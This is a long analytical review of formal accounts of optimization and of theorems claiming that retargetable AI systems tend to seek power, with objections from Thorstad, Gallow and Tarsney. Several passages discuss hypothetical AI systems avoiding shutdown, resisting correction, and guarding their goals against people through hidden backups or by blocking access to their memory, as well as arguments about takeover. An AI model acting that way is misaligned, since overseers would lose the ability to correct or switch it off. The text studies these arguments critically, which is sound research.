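The idea of defining purpose by where behaviour leads is much older than Flint's essay. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a "final condition", in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where enemy aircraft would be. The paper became central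 to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems.

Rosenblueth and colleagues explained most such behaviour by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Feedback doesn't guarantee convergence. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, and overshoot further the other way until it misses the light altogether. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to drink.

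Their category also has different boundaries from Flint's. Purposeful behaviour has to be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy itself. A ball rolling downhill gets its energy from whatever put it on the slope, so it presumably wouldn't count. But they count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful even if the snake gets no new information about the frog after the strike begins. If the frog moves, the snake misses, so a single strike has little of the robustness that Flint requires.

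Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization by how unlikely a random outcome is to be at least as good as the one that occurred. This requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. We divide the number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one by the total number of outcomes, then express that fraction in bits. If 4 outcomes out of 1,024 are at least as good, the fraction is 1 in 256, or 8 bits of optimization.

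Yudkowsky's definition is closer to Flint's robustness-based definition than Flint's contrast between them suggests. Yudkowsky also wrote that it makes sense to describe a system as optimizing when we can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final outcome. Like Flint's later definition, this combines disturbance with a small target. However, Yudkowsky is giving a rule for when the description is useful to an observer, while Flint is defining a property of the system.

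Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) raises a difficulty for any account of this kind. A controller, such as a system steering a rocket, follows only one path, so the target it hits is small only compared with things that could have happened but didn't. The same applies to Flint's basin. A tree grows once, from one seed, and nearly all of its basin consists of situations it was never in. We need repeated trials on similar systems, or a good model of this one, to say how large the basin is.

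Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) makes Flint's ideas more precise in Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Krakovna and Kumar take a pattern of cells p, a set C of surroundings we could place it in, and a set P of target states. The pattern is robust for P within C if the board reaches a state in P for every choice of surroundings in C. The basin is the largest set of surroundings for which this holds.

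Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is an eater. Gliders are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and an eater can destroy a glider that approaches along the right path, then return to its original form. A range of starting positions therefore end with only the eater on the board. A glider resembles the satellite because it doesn't return to its old path if a collision sends it off course. A block, a stationary square of four live cells, resembles the capped bottle.

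Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change produces a pattern that robustly achieves it. For example, rotating a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders, makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. Similarly, changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer changes its output. They suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because the surroundings can also make the small change. If a stray glider hits the computer's input, the computer produces a different answer.

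Dovetail, a group that does theoretical research on agents and optimization, defines an optimizing system by an ordering of states instead of a target set. In its *Optimization*, a system is optimizing if it moves up a given ordering. The companion note *Order-theoretic optimization* adds that one can think of the ordering as a preference, with some states better than others. An ordering suits goals with no final state, such as earning as much money as possible.

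Like Flint, Dovetail tends to accept that a ball rolling downhill is an optimizer. *Defining optimization* discusses such simple attractors under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". People usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither. Dovetail describes agents as the more interesting class. *Defining optimization* also says that researchers have not yet accepted any formal definition of optimization.

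### Objections to the definition

One reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the condition about perturbations is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a perturbation already converges by the first condition, and a system pushed outside may never return. On this view, Flint has redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint largely acknowledges.

This seems right for a single disturbance. Krakovna and Kumar include later disturbances in the starting position, for instance as a glider that will hit the pattern many steps later. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) treats the lifelike patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, as attractors. It notes that a full description of a creature's basin would show every perturbation the creature can survive, while testing one type of perturbation covers only part of the basin.

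The condition adds something if the disturbances never stop. If somebody puts the muddy ball back at 8 metres every time it reaches 4, it stays in the basin but never reaches the bottom. Convergence from every point in the basin guarantees recovery from any finite number of disturbances that leave the ball there, but not from an endless series of them. To guarantee that too, we would also have to specify how often the disturbances occur.

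It is harder to say how small the target set has to be. One reader asked whether a system would count if its target set had only one state fewer than the whole space. Flint's discussion of the universe suggests an answer. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible states are already close to that, so Flint says the universe either doesn't qualify or is an extremely weak optimizing system. We could extend this into a scale by comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target set. If the valley is 20 metres wide and the target region is 2 centimetres wide, the basin is 1,000 times larger than the target, or about 10 bits.

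A scale avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it requires a way to measure sets of states, and the result can depend on how we describe the system. Krakovna and Kumar do not choose a measure, but they consider counting the patterns in a set, counting the live cells in each pattern, and measuring how complicated the set is to specify.

Requiring a small target also excludes some capable systems. One reader imagined an advanced AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once somebody disturbs it. Its target set and its basin are the same, so the definition excludes it for the same reason as the capped bottle. This is awkward because guarding the present state is the sort of behaviour that worries people about machines resisting shutdown. One could reply by redefining the target as the states in which the chess set is in position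 and nobody is about to disturb it. The AI then moves from a larger set to a smaller one whenever it deals with a threat.

Another objection concerns programs that solve for an answer directly. To minimize x² − 6x, a program can differentiate it to get 2x − 6, set this equal to zero and solve for x = 3. The program doesn't improve an estimate step by step, yet it seems odd to call gradient descent on the same problem optimization but not this. A commenter suggested treating the computer's initial physical state as the starting point, since running the program still takes the computer through a series of states.

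That reply is partly right, because the program replaces whatever number was in the output cell with 3, so in that respect the computer does converge from many starting states. But the same is true of a program that writes 3 without solving anything. And if somebody changes the stored 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program answers 4 and never corrects itself. The definition seems to capture steering that continues over time better than finding the best answer.

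The reviewer who called the perturbation condition redundant objected more fundamentally that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system may be able to steer only one. If the definition doesn't require learning, the reviewer argued, a discussion of the dangers of optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from AI. Flint intends optimizing systems to be a wider category than goal-directed agents. But the reviewer pointed out that the essay gives a tree as its example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent, and never gives an AI system as one.

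### What the definition leaves out

Flint's systems have dynamics but no set of actions for a policy to choose from, which is the most important omission for the theorems. The definition doesn't require anything in the system to choose between actions, though a robot inside it may, and it doesn't compare what happened with any alternative. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to measure optimization, instead starts with a set of actions and a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if nobody acted.

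The definition doesn't include rewards either. We could assign a reward of 1 to every state in the target set and 0 to the rest, but other reward functions would fit the same behaviour. The definition also involves only one target set at a time, so there is no population of goals for a claim about "most" goals to describe. Physical retargetability comes closest to supplying one, since it concerns other targets the system could have had, but Flint uses it to compare optimizing systems and doesn't require it. The definition has no discount rate. Flint considers adding a time limit, so that a system counts as optimizing if it heads for its target until time T, but only because every real system eventually runs down.

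Robust convergence alone arguably doesn't lead a system to expand or protect itself. The ball recovers from a push, but it does nothing to make the next push less likely, and when it rolls away from the ridge, it isn't avoiding danger. The tree gathers water, light and nutrients flexibly, but it stops growing at full size. Its growth is also part of what it converges on, so we can't infer that it would gather resources to reach a different target.

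The argument doesn't depend on the ball and the tree being simple. In any state space with many states, we can pick one state t and define the dynamics as f(x) = t for every x. This system reaches its target in one step from any state, so it returns after any single disturbance. The target t can be any state, including one in which a machine is off, as with the corridor robot that switches itself off wherever it is.

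A system can meet Flint's definition without resisting shutdown, because the definition doesn't specify which disturbances a system has to survive. A defender of the link to power-seeking could reply that the worrying systems are those that withstand a much wider range of disturbances, including people's attempts to stop them. A robot that still gets the ball to the bottom after somebody tries to switch it off must have some way of dealing with the attempt. But that resistance follows from counting shutdown attempts among the disturbances, which the definition doesn't require.

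## The view that retargetable systems seek power without being optimal

Turner and Tadepalli argue that systems can tend to seek power without being optimal. This matters for the robots people train, which are unlikely to follow the best possible policy, so theorems about optimal policies may not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli trace the tendency to two facts. Staying alive makes more outcomes possible than dying does, and there are more ways to pick something from a large set than from a small one. If changing a system's settings can redirect its choices, then most settings lead it to pick an outcome from the larger set, even if it chooses badly.

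### Redirecting a choice

The argument needs two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a setting θ that affects what the system does. The probability that the system ends up in A under θ is p(A | θ). In the Pac-Man example with three endings, A contains only death, B contains the cherry and the apple, and θ is the list of utilities.

A setting doesn't have to be a goal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a player whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. The player dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. It doesn't value anything, but five of its six settings lead to survival.

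A system is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed shuffle, φ, reverses the choice for every setting that favours A:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

For a player who maximizes utility, φ can swap the utilities of death and the cherry. Simple retargetability guarantees that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. The theorems about optimal policies use "most" in this sense.

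Retargeting usually works in one direction only. Four of the six orderings of the utilities favour survival and two favour death, and no shuffle could turn all four into those two.

### Why several shuffles give a larger majority

Several suitable shuffles guarantee more than a bare majority if they don't overlap. A system is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n shuffles that meet three conditions:

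1. Each shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting settings are ones the system could have.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit of an n-fold retargetable system, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that k settings in an orbit favour A. The first shuffle turns them into k distinct settings that favour B. The second shuffle gives another k, which condition 3 guarantees are different from the first k. Together, the n shuffles give nk distinct settings that favour B. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in the orbit therefore favour B. The proof does not assume that the system chooses optimally, or even that p is a probability.

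The two-to-one majority depends on condition 3. Suppose a player dies if the utilities of death, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and survives under the other three orderings. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's turns every fatal ordering into one the player survives, so there are two suitable shuffles. But both shuffles produce the same three orderings, so the player survives under three orderings and dies under three.

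In the eight-state world from the theorems about optimal policies, the stronger theorem raises the guarantee from half of each orbit to three-quarters. The agent can stay forever in the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2. Swapping the terminal state's reward with the reward of each of the other three gives three shuffles that don't overlap, so avoiding the terminal state maximizes average reward for at least three-quarters of the versions of any reward function.

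We can check this with the eight reward functions that each reward a single state. Only one favours shutdown, and the four that reward L1, L2, R1 or R2 favour avoiding it. The remaining three reward the start or one of the entrances, where the agent can't stay, so they favour neither side in the long run. The majority is four to one, slightly more than the theorem guarantees. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in full Pac-Man, where the player has far more places to end up, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

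These majorities can behave strangely when there are more than two sets to compare. Suppose a system has three settings, and its probabilities for outcomes X, Y and Z are as follows:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y under two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z under two, and Z is more likely than X under two. We therefore can't always use the theorem's "most" to rank outcomes from most to least favoured.

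### Rules that choose badly

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to a range of decision rules. A minimizer picks the outcome with the lowest utility. A satisficer picks at random from the outcomes that are good enough. A Boltzmann-rational agent can pick any outcome, but the probability of each grows exponentially with its utility. Another rule picks an outcome at random regardless of utility, and a "stubborn" player always picks death.

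The table gives each rule's chance of survival in the three-ending version of Pac-Man, where the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3, and the Boltzmann agent has a temperature of 1, which sets how random its choices are. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six orderings.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
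| Maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann choice | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Random ending | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stubborn choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages agree because every rule except the stubborn one treats the endings alike apart from their utilities. Across the six orderings, each ending has each utility equally often, so each ending gets a third of the total probability. Two of the three endings require survival, so the average chance of survival is two thirds. This average doesn't depend on how sensibly the rule uses the utilities, so a minimizer survives as often as a maximizer.

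The theorem counts orderings instead of averaging probabilities, and the two methods give different impressions of the satisficer. In Turner and Tadepalli's figures for the satisficer, two of the six orderings favour survival and four are ties, although they say that two-thirds favour survival under all four of the rules they tabulate, including this one. The theorem still holds, because no ordering favours death.

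They also prove a general result about any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, including odd rules such as picking the option whose expected utility is closest to 1. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the one for optimal policies, but compares the probabilities of ending up in A and in B instead of the most the agent can earn from each. The result doesn't require optimality, but it still requires environmental symmetry, because B must contain a copy of A. For a majority of n to one, B must contain n copies that don't interfere with one another.

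The result matters for safety because some of these rules might seem to make an agent less extreme. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of its options, such as the best tenth, and its inventor presented it as a safer alternative to a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers have the same tendency if every option is equally likely before the rule discards the worse ones. They only conjecture that this extends to some other starting distributions. The theorem might therefore not apply to a quantilizer that starts from what people normally do, because people rarely do most of the things that are possible.

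The theorem does not cover the stubborn player because changing its utilities doesn't affect what it does. A less artificial example is a program that only imitates human players, since it has no utilities to swap. But a system can satisfy the formal condition even if we can't redirect it. The condition only restricts settings that favour A, so a player who picks the cherry under every setting automatically counts as retargetable from death to survival.

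### Random endings and random moves

A Pac-Man player who follows Turner and Tadepalli's random rule tends to stay alive, because the player picks an ending at random and then does whatever is needed to reach it. A player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare their rule to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random.

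Suppose the player has to pass ten junctions, each with a ghost on one side. There are ten ways to die, one at each junction, and 90 other endings beyond the last junction. A player who picks one of the 100 endings at random and goes there has a 90% chance of surviving. A player who turns at random at each junction has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of getting past all ten.

The view that power-seeking doesn't require optimality is easy to overstate. An agent can choose poorly among outcomes and still tend to stay alive, but it has to be able to bring about the outcomes it chooses. The first player chooses endings no better than the second player chooses turns, but the first knows how to reach the ending it chooses. This assumption is implicit in the three-ending example, where the player can reach any ending by walking to it.

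### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more demanding case, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because points are rare, so a program can play for a long time without any sign that it is doing well.

The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose first that the reward depends only on the opening action. The reward for "down" can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four actions, so among the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards, at least four times as many favour some other action as favour "down". The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries actions, records their rewards and settles on the one that seems best. If it explores on a fifth of its turns, it has at most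 a 0.6% chance of not trying the best action in 100 turns.

Suppose that the player dies unless it opens with "down". A player rewarded for particular actions still tends to choose something else, and dies. If the player is rewarded for final outcomes instead, most versions of it favour "down", because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond that move. A claim that a system is retargetable therefore has to specify whether its settings redirect its actions or its outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful to designers.

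They then ask whether a player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. If the reward depends on the final screen, the player usually does, because leaving makes many more screens possible, with other rooms, more combinations of items and more point totals. If 50 times as many screens require leaving as don't, at least 50 times as many versions of each reward function favour leaving as favour staying.

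However, most reward functions over screens would look like random noise to a person, and nobody would choose them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider a reward with only four settings, which are the values of the four kinds of item. A player who stays in the first room can end up with a key or nothing, while a player who leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the four values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the key is worth the most in 6 of the 24 orders, and another item is in the other 18. For a player who gets the best available result, leaving is therefore best in at least 18 orders. The number could be higher because even a player who values keys most might do better by collecting other items as well.

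For programs that learn, the answer depends on how well they explore. DQN (deep Q-network) is a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games from the images on the screen. Turner and Tadepalli argue that we can't retarget it out of the first room by changing the values of the items:

1. In published results, DQN scored zero in this game, so it never got as far as picking up the first key.
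2. The other items are all outside the room, and the player needs the key to leave.
3. DQN therefore never picks up any item during training, and receives a reward of zero at every step.
4. Changing an item's value only changes rewards that DQN never receives, so it learns the same behaviour.

DQN is in effect stubborn here. It doesn't prefer the first room, but it never discovers that it could do anything else.

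Turner and Tadepalli next imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it learns to stay in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword should make it leave. (Their example has a wrinkle, because this player can also finish with both items. If each has a positive value, the best policy always leaves. The swap only matters for a learner that falls short of the best policy, though such learners are the ones the argument is supposed to cover.)

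Go-Explore, a later algorithm, keeps track of promising places it has found and returns to them before exploring further. Turner and Tadepalli think it could probably find many combinations of items and so would be much more retargetable than DQN.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves results for idealized players and infers DQN's failure from scores reported in other work. It reports no experiment that trains DQN or Go-Explore with different item values to see where they go. If someone ran that test and Go-Explore left the room under most item values while DQN left under none, the result would support the view that better learners are more retargetable, but it would not show that the same holds outside a game.

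### From better training to more power-seeking

The strongest form of the view concerns the process that trains an agent. A good training method is useful because it works for many tasks, so changing the reward has to change what the trained agent achieves. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a reward of 1 for staying at the start of a game and 0 for everything else. Almost any method can train an agent to earn this reward by standing still. If we move the reward to the end of the game, a weak method fails, while a strong one trains the agent to finish the game. The strong method is more useful and also more retargetable towards outcomes that require surviving to the end.

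They expect the same pattern in the real world. In 2022 they wrote that trained agents weren't dangerous because the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On this account, an agent that falls short of the optimum is safe only while it can't find the outcomes that require power, and developers are working to remove that limitation.

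The argument from retargetability is better than one that assumes optimal policies, because it fits how people build AI systems. In his 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner dismissed the earlier results as irrelevant to alignment but said that the follow-up paper treated reward functions more realistically. In that paper, the reward can be a setting of the training process, and changing it produces different agents.

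But the step from a capable training process to a retargetable one is speculative, as Turner and Tadepalli say. The theorem requires that every reward that leads to an agent without power, or at least every such reward in the set we are counting, can be suitably shuffled to produce a power-seeking agent. An all-zero reward fails this requirement if the learner stays in the first room when it gets no reward, because shuffling zeros changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case from their analysis of learning algorithms.

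They also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world. A training process might not be retargetable, or the agent might be aligned with human interests, in which case we might want it to protect itself, as in their example of a map-making robot that should avoid being deactivated. The theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to infinite environments that the agent only partly observes, and the real world may be one.

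### Two kinds of retargetability

Turner has described this notion of retargetability as similar to Flint's, except that the change need not be microscopic. What matters is that it alters a setting of the decision procedure. The resemblance is real. When we edit a few memory registers to send Flint's robot to a different place with its vase, we are also changing a setting that determines the outcome. But physical retargetability and parametric retargetability make different demands:

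| | Physical | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| What we change | the physical system, very slightly | a setting, by shuffling it |
| How often this must work | at least once | for every setting that favours A |
| What must result | a different target set | an outcome in B that is likelier than one in A |
| Must the system still converge robustly? | yes | no |

Physical retargetability doesn't imply parametric retargetability, which the power-seeking argument needs. Suppose a heating system's thermostat can be set to any whole number of degrees from 10 to 30, which gives 21 set points. A tiny change to the system's memory gives it a new target temperature, and it still brings the house back to that temperature after somebody opens a window, so it is physically retargetable. Let A contain the outcomes in which a person who tries to switch the heating off succeeds, and B those in which the person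 fails. All 21 set points lead to A, and shuffling them never produces one that leads to B, so the system is not parametrically retargetable from A to B.

A thermostat with 21 set points is parametrically retargetable between temperatures. If A is a house at 21 degrees and B is a house at any of the other temperatures, then 20 of the 21 set points favour B. This is an instance of the theorem with n = 20, but it has nothing to do with power. Higher set points burn more fuel, but no set point requires the thermostat to control anything it doesn't already control. A majority for the larger set amounts to power-seeking only if the system has to gain or keep power to reach that set, which the theorem doesn't establish.

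The implication also fails in the other direction. The rule that picks a random ending trivially satisfies the parametric condition, because survival is more likely than death under every setting, but it has no target set that it keeps returning to. It may head for the cherry in one game and the apple in the next, regardless of the utilities. A player could treat the ending it has picked as a target for the rest of that game and correct course if pushed away, but the rule doesn't require this. A player who follows a fixed list of moves would also satisfy the rule.

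Even a system with a stable target can be parametrically retargetable without being physically retargetable. Suppose a tray has one hollow on the left and two on the right, and gentle shaking always brings a ball to rest in the deepest one. If the depths are 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, four of the six ways to arrange them put the ball on the right. The depths are a setting, and swapping them redirects the ball, so the system is parametrically retargetable from left to right. But digging a hollow deeper is not a microscopic change, and in any one tray the ball always ends up in the same hollow, so it would be odd to say that it seeks the right-hand side.

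### When a system protects its target

Robustness and physical retargetability can conflict. Flint's robot has both because its robustness involves the vase, while its retargetability involves its goal memory. Suppose the robot keeps three copies of its destination and regularly replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. This makes it more robust, but changing one copy no longer retargets it, because the robot treats the change as a disturbance and corrects it. Krakovna and Kumar suspected this kind of conflict in the Game of Life.

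Changing two copies at once would still retarget the robot. But a more capable system might check its memory against a hidden backup, or stop people from reaching the memory. It would have a reason to do so under Bostrom's thesis. A system that protected its goal this well would be a worrying power-seeker, yet it would score low on Flint's measure of physical retargetability.

This case is compatible with Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which treats retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Before the factory builds the robot, its engineers can enter any destination. If most of those destinations require the robot to stay switched on, the theorem can apply to the factory, even if the robot resists any change to its destination from the moment it leaves. The theorem describes the range of robots the factory could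 have built. There is a separate dispute about whether we can infer anything from that range about the robot it did build, and Thorstad expects many of the objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to the later ones that extend them.

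## The view that counting goals does not predict what a system will do

We can't use the range of systems that a process could have produced to predict what one of them will do unless we know how likely the process was to produce each. Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubt that we can learn this by counting goals, and Turner has come to share some of their doubts. The problem is worse for robust convergence, because Flint's definition gives only one target, so there is nothing to count.

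### How a theorem can hold for every distribution

It matters which goals are likely, even though the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover a wide range of distributions over reward functions.

Suppose the corridor robot's designers nearly always want it to switch itself off. The robot's only reward has a 90% chance of being at "off", a 5% chance of being at the desk, and a 5% chance of being at the window. A far-sighted robot then ends up in the room only 10% of the time. The theorem about shutdown still holds, because shuffling the three places gives two more distributions, one with 90% on the desk and one with 90% on the window, and the robot ends up in the room 95% of the time under both. Two of the three distributions therefore favour the room, although the one the designers use does not.

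If we thought the three distributions equally likely, we could predict a two-thirds chance that the robot ends up in the room. The theorem doesn't support that assumption, and Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that it may be false. But they also say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where the theorems apply.

That last step treats ignorance as a reason to consider the shuffled versions equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and its results depend heavily on how one divides up the possibilities. Thorstad points out, for example, that the count changes if designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones.

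### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

One of Thorstad's objections, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. That argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. On Thorstad's reading, the theorems support only the claim that an agent with such goals would resist attempts to shut it down. This answers the objection that we could simply turn a dangerous agent off, but it gives no reason to expect a dangerous agent in the first place.

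Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap and objects to both. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and that people also like to keep their options open but don't go to catastrophic lengths to do so. The second is to argue that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But in Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

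Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

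Thorstad's reading is a little narrow, because the theorems about shutdown cover agents with many kinds of goals, including harmless ones. But the gap is real, because only a conjecture links these theorems to gathering resources. An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to control anything else. That would still be a problem if its goal were slightly wrong, because people couldn't correct it.

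### An agent that would rather be off

Thorstad's other main objection applies even to the claim about shutdown. In the eight-state world, an agent might value being off at 3, each of the two inner states on the left at 2, each of those on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the value of "off" with that of a state on the right, the agent goes right instead, and if we swap it with that of a state on the left, the agent goes left.

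This agent's values have 1,680 distinct shuffled versions, counting the original. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, 1,210 of them favour avoiding shutdown, 321 favour shutdown and 149 favour neither. But the agent acts on its own values, and it shuts down every time. Thorstad calls facts about the shuffled versions "motivationally inert", because they have no influence on what the agent does.

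The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had one of the other versions of its goal. Thorstad takes this to be the most natural reading of the argument. On this reading, the agent wants to shut down only by luck, and if we trained many similar agents, many would want to stay on. But Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include learning or training, so it can't show which values an agent might easily have had.

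Thorstad compares this to choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives somebody who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, and it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of these values that favour a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that Thorstad commits one.

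The example shows that having more bad options doesn't by itself make a bad choice more likely. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because we can be confident about Thorstad only by drawing on what we know about how people grow up and what they come to value, and people disagree about whether training gives AI systems equally reliable values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity. That prediction needs evidence about training, just as the opposite one does.

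### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires, and asks what would follow. Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. The desires are random in the sense that the numbers all have the same expected value, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and the numbers for different worlds are independent.

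If Sia has only one choice to make, between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one kills her and the other keeps her alive. Any bias towards survival must therefore come from something else, such as what she can do afterwards.

Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance, if the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). An action sure to lead to one world is worth as much as that world, while an action that might lead to any of ten worlds is worth an average of ten values, which is usually closer to the middle. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, three actions have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. This bias doesn't clearly favour gaining power, since Sia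 may find it hard to predict what she would do after improving her own mind.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She may care about whether her desires change, so getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones are different worlds. She compares the world she would reach by changing her desires with the better of the two she could reach by keeping them. If the strengths of her desires for the three worlds are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

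The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she wants only one of them and knows what is coming, there is a one-in-five chance that she prefers the first day's prize to the other four and takes it. The two-to-one majority for survival in Pac-Man arises in the same way.

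Gallow warns that a bias towards keeping options open is not a bias towards self-preservation. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more possible choices.

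These biases do not make any particular action likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Eliminating people also might not give Sia more choices, because other agents tend to force her to make choices. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

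The weak point in the argument is the assumption that different worlds have unrelated values. An agent that wants paperclips should value a world with 1,001 of them about as much as a world with 1,000. If most agents want more of something, whatever it is, then energy or money might help most of them get it. Under Gallow's assumption, agents' values have no such pattern, so general resources don't help in this way. Gallow has replied to critics that this is the right assumption to question, but that they should say which distribution they would use instead. The same request applies to people who rely on counting goals, since weighting goals equally is also a choice of distribution.

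### Where knowing about power helps

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow does. The agent's utilities must come from a probability distribution that treats every shuffled version of a utility function as equally likely, rules none out, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes, but the utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent. Assuming that shuffled versions are equally likely turns a majority in the count of goals into a prediction about what the agent will do. Tarsney defends this assumption as a way to describe complete ignorance of an agent's goals, and doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

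One of Tarsney's results does not depend on counting goals. If an agent can bring about everything from one position that it could from another, and more, no goal makes the more limited position better. Tarsney suggests that survival roughly meets this condition, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, with much the same results as if it had been destroyed.

This avoids Thorstad's objection, but only for agents that are indifferent between being off and being idle. Thorstad's agent values being off at 3, and it wouldn't get that value by staying on and doing nothing. Turner and colleagues allow for such goals by giving the terminal state its own reward, so these goals have to be included in the count.

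Even with the symmetry assumption, many pairs of positions have no ranking that predicts which one an agent prefers. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two agents.

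| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

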